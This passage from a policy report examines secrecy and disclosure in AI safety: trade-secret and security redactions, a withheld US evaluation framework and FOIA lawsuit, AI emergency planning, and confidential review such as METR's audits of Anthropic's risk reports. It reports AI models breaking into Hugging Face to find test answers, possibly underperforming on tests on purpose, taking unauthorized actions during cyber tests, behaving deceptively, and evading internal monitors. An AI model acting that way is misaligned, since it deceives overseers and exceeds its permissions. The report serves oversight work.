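Companies also withhold information to protect their profits or their reputation. California lets a developer redact trade secrets as well as security details, and the Seoul commitments make exceptions for both "sensitive commercial information" and information that would increase risk. Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes secrecy meant to keep attackers out from secrecy meant to keep a company ahead of its competitors.

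Belfield's examples show how much commercial and security reasons for secrecy can differ. Competitors could use the amount of computing power a company plans to use for training to learn about its costs and the likely abilities of its next model, but a hacker would gain almost nothing from it. Descriptions of the training data also have commercial value, and Belfield notes an allegation that publishing them could reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. A company that trained on such material could give a true commercial reason for secrecy while also wanting to hide its use of that material.

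A trade secret can be worth protecting, since companies invest less in ideas that rivals can copy for free. But revealing one mostly costs a company revenue, and a regulator should weigh it as a financial loss. Software companies have long cited trade secrets as a reason against openness, but Hall and colleagues observe that greater transparency doesn't seem to have severely damaged their industry.

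Government agencies have no competitors, but Swire argues that they still have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for the public, because they face no market penalty for it.

Security can also be just one of the motives behind a law. The 1999 act that restricted the chemical scenarios also exempted fuels such as propane from the planning rules when retailers held them for sale, which the industry had wanted. That exemption was unrelated to the security danger, which may have been real.

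A regulator can partly tell whether a company is withholding a passage for security or to hide a weak plan by asking to see it in confidence. A company that fears only hackers should have little objection to a reader who is bound to secrecy and stores the text safely, while one hiding a weak plan has reason to object. The regulator can also consider whether the company would have withheld a favourable result of the same kind. If it publishes the biology tests that its models pass and cites security only for the others, security is probably not the whole reason.

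### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The best argument for more secrecy in AI is that publishing a test can ruin it. A good cipher stays just as strong when attackers know how it works, but a model may score well on a published test because its developer trained it on the answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. Hall and colleagues, who favour openness, know of no good equivalent to this problem in security research.

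The model may also be the adversary. OpenAI said that the models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, to appear harmless, if it recognized the questions, and its training data might include anything its developer had published. In the break-even example, only a quarter of emergencies involved an adversary who had read the plan. If all of them did, the loss would rise to 20 points and outweigh the 12-point gain.

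Faults may also be harder to repair. Hall and colleagues cite Sam Marks's suggestion, which draws on Jeff Kaufman's work, that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security because weaknesses are difficult to fix in both AI and biology. A software company can release a fix within days, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. If a biological test reveals a dangerous method and no defence exists, the evidence that disclosure speeds up repairs does not support publishing it.

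This is a strong argument for withholding live questions and biological details, but not for withholding most of a plan. Publishing the pause conditions wouldn't give a model the answers to the test. Goodhart's law also applies to the developer, which can tune a model to pass a secret test without anyone outside noticing. Hall and colleagues warn that describing an AI system without its metrics would leave readers with a seriously incomplete understanding of it. A developer could reduce both problems by publishing its method and having an outside body write fresh questions for each model.

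Leaving the questions out of the published plan may not hide them from the model. AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a model with access to the company's files might find the questions there.

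## What do governments keep secret about their own AI plans?

The US government has classified its tests for dangerous AI models and is withholding the seven-page framework for deciding which models officials examine and who gets early access. Secrecy is much easier to justify for the tests than for the framework. For AI emergencies, a lack of dedicated plans may be a bigger problem than secrecy. The UK, the EU and the US have published general plans for crises or cyberattacks, but there is little public sign that any of them is hiding a finished plan for AI.

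### How the US framework became secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order tells several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies.

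The order gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for working with developers. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a developer that takes part asks the government whether its model is covered. If it is, officials get exclusive access for up to 30 days before release, and selected "trusted partners" can then use the model before the public does. The order doesn't say that this framework is classified.

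The government began controlling access before it had finished the framework. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led to a worldwide suspension of public access to two of the company's models. One of them, Mythos 5, came back at first only for trusted partners. The partners' names and the criteria for selecting them remained secret. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

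On August 3, the White House said it had finished its AI framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the government wasn't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The next day, officials briefed a group of invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited sources who said the White House didn't plan to publish the text, and reported that companies that weren't invited remained "in the dark". But Semafor reported that officials had also told the invited companies that officials planned a public event to promote the framework.

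### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the US, asked four federal agencies for records on August 7 and sued them under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. It wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It proposed a court order requiring the agencies to hand over the records by September 30, along with a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it (Protect Democracy, 2026).

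One of the agencies, the White House's science policy office, released 132 pages in mid-September. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus found that it had redacted nearly everything of interest. He writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the pages revealed little except that two senior technology officials were part of the discussion. That month Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement.

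On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, replied on behalf of all four agencies. It said it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, gives the fullest account of the letter and index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information, whose reporters also saw the letter, confirms the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

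| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

**Exemption 1** protects classified national security information. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is surprising because a White House official seemed to call the document unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain part of a classified threshold. But agencies normally have to release whatever they can separate from the classified material, and it is hard to believe that every sentence of a seven-page procedure would help an enemy.

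**Exemption 3** covers records that another law keeps confidential. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. That law seems to fit a company's report of a software flaw better than it fits rules the government wrote itself.

**Exemption 4** covers confidential commercial information. The government says it drew the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. A competitor could use such a list to poach customers, which is a plausible reason to hide the partners' names but not the criteria for choosing them.

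**Exemption 5** protects privileged communications, including legal advice and officials' discussions before a decision. It fits the draft order well because the draft includes a discussion with government lawyers, but it fits a finished framework less well, especially one that officials have shown to outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework and told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which may be harder to overcome because it can cover finished documents as well as drafts.

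A judge would have to decide whether these claims are valid. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them when it published its account on November 6.

### Who wants secrecy, and who objects

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a good reason to hide live test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result. The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

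Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks", in comments the institute republished. Publishing the framework would only partly answer her objection, because the benchmarks would remain classified. Outsiders would also need to see some results, and the government has become less open about those. In June, the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its findings. By November the center had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

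The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* raises another objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Publication would make this arrangement more visible, but it wouldn't give anyone else the power to correct a bad decision.

Companies that weren't at the briefing complain that they can't sensibly decide whether to join the voluntary framework without knowing its terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller and open-source developers also fear losing customers to "government-approved" rivals. According to The Next Web, more than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Some of the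 excluded companies may never have a model advanced enough for review, but they can't plan for the threshold without knowing what it is.

"Reed's view", a column in Semafor, argues instead that the government isn't hiding the ball because there "isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and the column predicts that the reviews will mainly give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The October index shows that a written framework exists, but it may not contain a good way to judge whether a model is dangerous, so the column could still be right about the substance.

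### Publish the threshold, hide the test

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) proposes a compromise. She accepts that security reviews are reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she points to export controls, for which the government has published thresholds for decades, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip. These let companies work out whether the rules apply to them while the government keeps its assessment methods secret.

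Under her proposal, officials would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. They would also set a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Developers could appeal decisions to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

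The comparison with encryption is limited, because a company can read the length of a key from its own design but has to test a model to find out how well it can hack. If the only accepted test is classified, the company can't tell whether its model would trigger a review, even if the pass mark is published. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, alongside the classified tests. She acknowledges that computing power is a crude measure, because additional training that uses little of it can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold.

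Her proposal would still make most of the procedure public with little loss of security. Some U.S. senators have asked for a similar split. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an unclassified account of the government's process and standards within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

### How good is the framework?

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the August briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review.

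The missing definitions suggest that the framework is vague, although the classified threshold may supply some of them. The framework's length also suggests vagueness. Under the order, it was expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and the use of models, among other subjects. Seven pages leave little room for detail on each, unless the framework relies on other documents. Still, a short procedure that names a decision-maker and a deadline could be better than a longer one without them.

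The framework's scope leaves clearer gaps. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to release, so a review could miss dangers during training and early internal use. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, happened during OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, even though officials can't recall the weights once they are released. The day after the briefing, The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

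The October index shows that officials began clearing trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were making these decisions without a finished text. The government cited only the draft order from May as the framework's legal authority. It may never have written a separate legal analysis, or the narrowed request may not have covered one. The index also lists no record described as participation terms for GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July. Those terms may not exist, so they shouldn't be counted as another secret document.

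None of this shows whether officials follow the framework or whether their tests detect dangerous models. The government's capacity is a concern. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies setting up the tests, has lost a third of its staff. The Commerce Department's testing center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. But understaffed agencies can still write a sound framework, and the NSA may be doing most of the technical work.

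The administration has been more open about what it expects of companies. Six companies signed a voluntary accord in September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, teams to check them, outside auditors and a board committee. In early December, the White House announced deadlines, including December 31 for hiring an auditor and January 31, 2027 for minimum standards, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired its auditor on time, but they can't learn anything about the government's own tests from the accord.

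### Plans for an AI emergency

Officials need an emergency plan for when a model is causing serious harm, because a testing framework doesn't cover how to respond. If a government hasn't published an emergency plan for AI, it may have a secret one, an unfinished draft or nothing.

The UK's public plan for crises in general, the Cabinet Office's Amber Book, explains how ministers and officials meet in an emergency and how one department takes the lead. The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified risk assessment, described AI in 2023 as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency. An analyst can work out from these documents how the government would organize itself, but not how it would get an American company to cut off a model.

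British officials have been fairly open about one AI incident. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests in July, Nolan reports. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. It is now building real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. Outsiders learned more about a weakness in British testing from this disclosure than they could have from the general crisis plan.

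The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and it lets the European Commission require them to restrict or withdraw a model. In 2025, the EU also adopted a public blueprint for responding to large cyberattacks. The blueprint should help if a model attacks computer networks across several countries, but it would be less useful if a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

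The US has had a public National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016, but it is still working out its arrangements for AI. At a White House meeting in November, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, described his work with AI companies on protocols for reporting incidents, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The president's AI task force also urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, to encourage them to report more incidents. Although the meeting was closed to the public, the protocols aren't a secret emergency plan, because officials are still negotiating them.

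California's laws on AI incidents are further along than its plans for responding to them. SB 53 sets deadlines for developers to report incidents to the state's disaster agency, but it doesn't set out how the state would respond. The governor's proposal for emergency shutdown orders would fill part of that gap.

| Government | What it has published | Dedicated plan for AI emergencies | What outsiders can't tell |
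|---|---|---|---|
| UK | General crisis plan; public risk register | None publicly known | How it would get a foreign developer to shut a model down |
| EU | Incident-reporting rules; blueprint for cyberattacks | None publicly known | Who would lead if the harm weren't a cyberattack |
| US | National plan for cyber incidents | None publicly known; reporting protocols in progress | Who would take charge, and under what legal authority |
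| California | Incident-reporting deadlines; shutdown proposal | None publicly known | What the disaster agency would do after receiving a report |

The best evidence of what the US government could do in an emergency is its June directive to Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave the company ninety minutes to comply, using an export-control power it had never used for this purpose. Customers lost a service they depended on without warning. The directive dealt with public access, so it is weak evidence of whether officials could stop a model running out of control inside a company's own network.

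## Can confidential expert review replace publication?

Confidential review can replace only part of what publication does. Experts who see a developer's unpublished evidence have found errors that no outside reader could have caught, and Anthropic has revised its risk reports in response. But these reviewers can't force a company to act, they need its permission to see the evidence, and they haven't been checking whether it weakens its promises over time.

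### The case for auditors

Suppose a developer announces that its new model failed a test of dangerous skills. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know exactly how the company ran the test, whether the result would hold in other conditions, and whether the company left out less favourable results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone can't settle such questions, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep much of the evidence confidential and it often takes an expert to interpret it. They propose a system like financial auditing, in which independent experts read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

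The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses its own models, protects its information and makes safety decisions. An audit limited to released products wouldn't have covered the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Some of the paper's authors work at organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from demand for audits.

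Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much their conclusions depend on trusting the company. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would go further, to the point where auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

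Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A company could limit leaks by showing the most sensitive items to a few auditors on its own premises.

The two highest levels aren't feasible yet. For now, then, even a good audit can't exclude the possibility that the company misled its auditors.

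### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can get deeper access through an "embedded assessment", in which they work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) compares this with nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant.

METR carried out the first such review in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One flaw could make the system misclassify agents' activity, which would then probably go unmonitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so publishing a fuller safety framework wouldn't have helped an outsider find it.

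After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating what the agents had done. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In October, METR reported that the two groups had also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

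Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised outside evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised them access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence because a company's internal systems change too quickly for evaluators to learn much from occasional visits.

Embedding evaluators also carries risks. They may overhear trade secrets, and staff may move awkward conversations to places where evaluators can't follow. Courts could also demand their notes, as when a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Hackers target reviewers too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. That danger is smaller when evaluators work on the developer's own computers,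 which is one argument for embedding them instead of sending them documents.

### What evaluators could publish

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for telling the public about an assessment.

| What evaluators publish | What this protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Security details, trade secrets and the company's reputation | Outsiders can't tell that a review took place or press for changes |
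| A statement that a review took place | All of the findings | Readers may mistake the review for approval |
| A summary of the findings | Most of the supporting evidence | Readers can't check the evidence, and near misses may drop out |
| A detailed report | Only the passages that the developer may redact | More work and delay, and more risk of exposing a weakness, so fewer developers may volunteer |

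They recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. A developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then say publicly which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress.

A developer might also negotiate an exit clause that lets it withhold the findings as long as the public is told that the assessment took place. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were bad, so readers would have good reason to assume that any withheld findings were bad.

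### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The longest public record of confidential review comes from METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's models would act against its wishes in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

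For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted text, the internal review and samples of test data. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic hadn't trained the model to make its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) look harmless. A model trained that way might learn to hide bad intentions from anyone monitoring its reasoning.

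Anthropic first said that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so at least a dozen of the original issues no longer appeared. METR agreed that the risk was low, but it had managed to interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and it couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much its training had grown.

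The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. In its private answers, Anthropic admitted that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

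METR was most critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.

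Five of the 16 initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them, and four then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had disclosed that it followed up with five people, so a careful reader could have questioned the survey. But finding the miscount required access to the company's account of the follow-ups.

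METR expected Anthropic to correct the error. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the section's conclusion but calls the evidence for it inadequate. METR based its agreement mostly on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use.

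### Did the redactions matter?

In the first two reviews, METR assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions, the reasons given for them, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the redacted text was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

| Review | What Anthropic redacted | Whether it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Details of training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Only the details comparing Opus 4 with earlier and later models did; METR thought Anthropic was right to redact them |
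| March 2026 | Five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety | Not much; METR thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage at little cost |
| May 2026 | Nothing that Anthropic asked METR to judge | METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published its other evidence |

In the first case, the hidden details helped show that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessor. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic noted in the public report that it had shared an estimate of the increase in training. Readers still couldn't see the figure, but they knew that it existed and that an outsider had considered it, which they couldn't have learned from an unreviewed redaction.

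The May review shows a limit of this method. A reviewer can judge the passages a company blacks out, but a company can also leave evidence out of its report altogether. In March, too, METR learned things in private correspondence and did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them.

Marking every omission gets harder when more companies are involved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR publish without their approval, but Charnock and colleagues note that some supporting context was left out without any mark showing where. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation let OpenAI redact any unpublished information beyond an agreed description of the work.

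### Finding errors and getting them fixed

Confidential reviewers are clearly better than public readers at finding errors in unpublished evidence. The training mistake and the miscounted survey both came to light because METR could question Anthropic, which had agreed to answer.

However, METR's small team said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research really gives an early warning for automation in other fields, such as biology. Publication lets any specialist try. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with different skills could work together. This would help, but they would still investigate only the questions they thought of.

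METR's March review also relied on outside researchers' published tests, including one in which Opus 4.6 behaved deceptively while running a simulated business. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's reason for correcting its reports is less clear. METR couldn't order any changes, but Anthropic knew that METR planned to publish any remaining disagreements. Part of the pressure therefore came from the prospect of publication, which an entirely secret review would lack. British ministers, for example, did little with the confidential findings of Exercise Cygnus.

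A reviewer with legal powers wouldn't need to rely on public embarrassment, as the banking regulators showed when they rejected living wills. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take unresolved problems to a senior safety official at the company, then to its board or another oversight body, and in serious cases to the government. METR's public account of its March work at Anthropic describes no such procedure, although Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

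Most of the recorded changes improved Anthropic's documents, which doesn't necessarily make its models safer. METR finished all three reviews after Anthropic had released the models concerned. The monitoring exercises are better evidence of a practical benefit, because they revealed faults the companies could fix in systems they were using.

### Noticing when a promise weakens

Publication is better than confidential review for tracking changes to a company's promises. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026, the same month that METR began reviewing the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR's job was to assess claims about a model, not to compare versions of the company's framework. Zhu later used the public texts to trace how the promises had been weakened.

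A confidential reviewer could in principle do this better than Zhu, by comparing unredacted versions and checking them against internal rules. But the reviewer's assignment would have to include that comparison, and the same reviewer would have to return for each new version. Rotating reviewers helps keep them independent but makes it more likely that nobody remembers the old wording. If the reviewer missed a change in a secret plan, nobody else could catch it.

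Reviewers can at least stop an old approval from covering a new plan. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer held.

METR has also shown how to record changes. When Anthropic revised its reports in 2026, METR published reviews of the old and new versions, with a list of every issue it had removed. Few developers explain changes to their own frameworks as thoroughly.

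### Who controls the reviewer?

A reviewer who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to go easy on it. For both 2026 reviews, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave Anthropic the right to veto publication altogether. Anthropic didn't use the veto. It asked METR to reveal less about the model's training in one minor point of the March review, and requested no redactions in the May review. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

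The veto was less dangerous than it sounds, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way. If the review had not been published, people would have asked why. But this announcement protects against suppression only once a review has started, and a company that can choose when to invite reviewers may prefer to do so when it expects favorable findings.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates how voluntary outside review still is. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request one but hadn't. METR did publish reviews of two sections that autumn, after the report came out.

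Charnock and colleagues would bar payments that depend on the outcome and significant commercial ties between evaluators and the companies they assess. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at the company or one of its rivals. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body to supervise the auditors. These rules would help, but even an unpaid reviewer still depends on the company to grant access again, unless the law requires it to.

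Public readers don't need anyone's permission to review a safety plan, so they have little reason to soften their criticism. But they work mainly from what the company has chosen to disclose.

### California's attempt to build an audit system

California has begun to address who can act as a reviewer. AB 1405 creates the state's registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on that law and on SB 813, its companion on independent safety assessors, according to Random Lengths News, whose article closely follows the governor's own account.

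The laws should make it easier to find a credible auditor, but a company still needs a reason to hire one. The recommendations Newsom released on November 18 would give companies that reason by requiring independent testing against state standards, even before a model is released. The requirement would cover internal testing, during which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

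An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own plan may have to approve a company that promised almost nothing. State standards would fix this weakness, which auditors can't fix themselves. Mandatory testing would also make reviewers less reliant on an invitation, though much would still depend on who chooses and pays the verifier.

### Combining review with publication

Publication and confidential review can make up for some of each other's faults. Lawmakers could combine them in at least three ways.

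| Combination | What it does well | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary, with full access for a regulator | Officials can examine details too sensitive to publish | The regulator misses or tolerates a weak plan, and the public can't tell |
| Redacted text, with a reviewer's statement on the redactions | Readers learn whether the hidden passages matter | The company leaves evidence out of the text altogether, or weakens a promise between reviews |
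| Full public text, with an itemized list of changes | Readers can see when a promise weakens | The company breaks the promise, or relies on faulty tests that nobody outside can see |

The EU's Code of Practice is close to the first combination. It depends heavily on the regulator's skill and willingness to act, and the public can judge little about either from a summary. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its own assessment of each plan, as American regulators did for the banks.

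Anthropic and METR have tried the second. A reviewer could close part of the gap by also stating whether the company left any important evidence out of the report, and by comparing the new text with the old.

The third, which Zhu proposes for frameworks, needs no confidential access. An independent auditor could strengthen it by confirming that the list of changes is complete and that the company has kept its promises.

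The combinations suit different documents, so a law could use all of them. A framework consists mostly of promises, which a developer can publish in full with a list of changes. A risk report relies on test results and training details, some of which should be redacted and assessed by a reviewer. The first combination suits the details of how a company protects its model weights. A company could still deceive the auditor and the regulator. Until the higher assurance levels become feasible, employees willing to report the deception may be the best protection.
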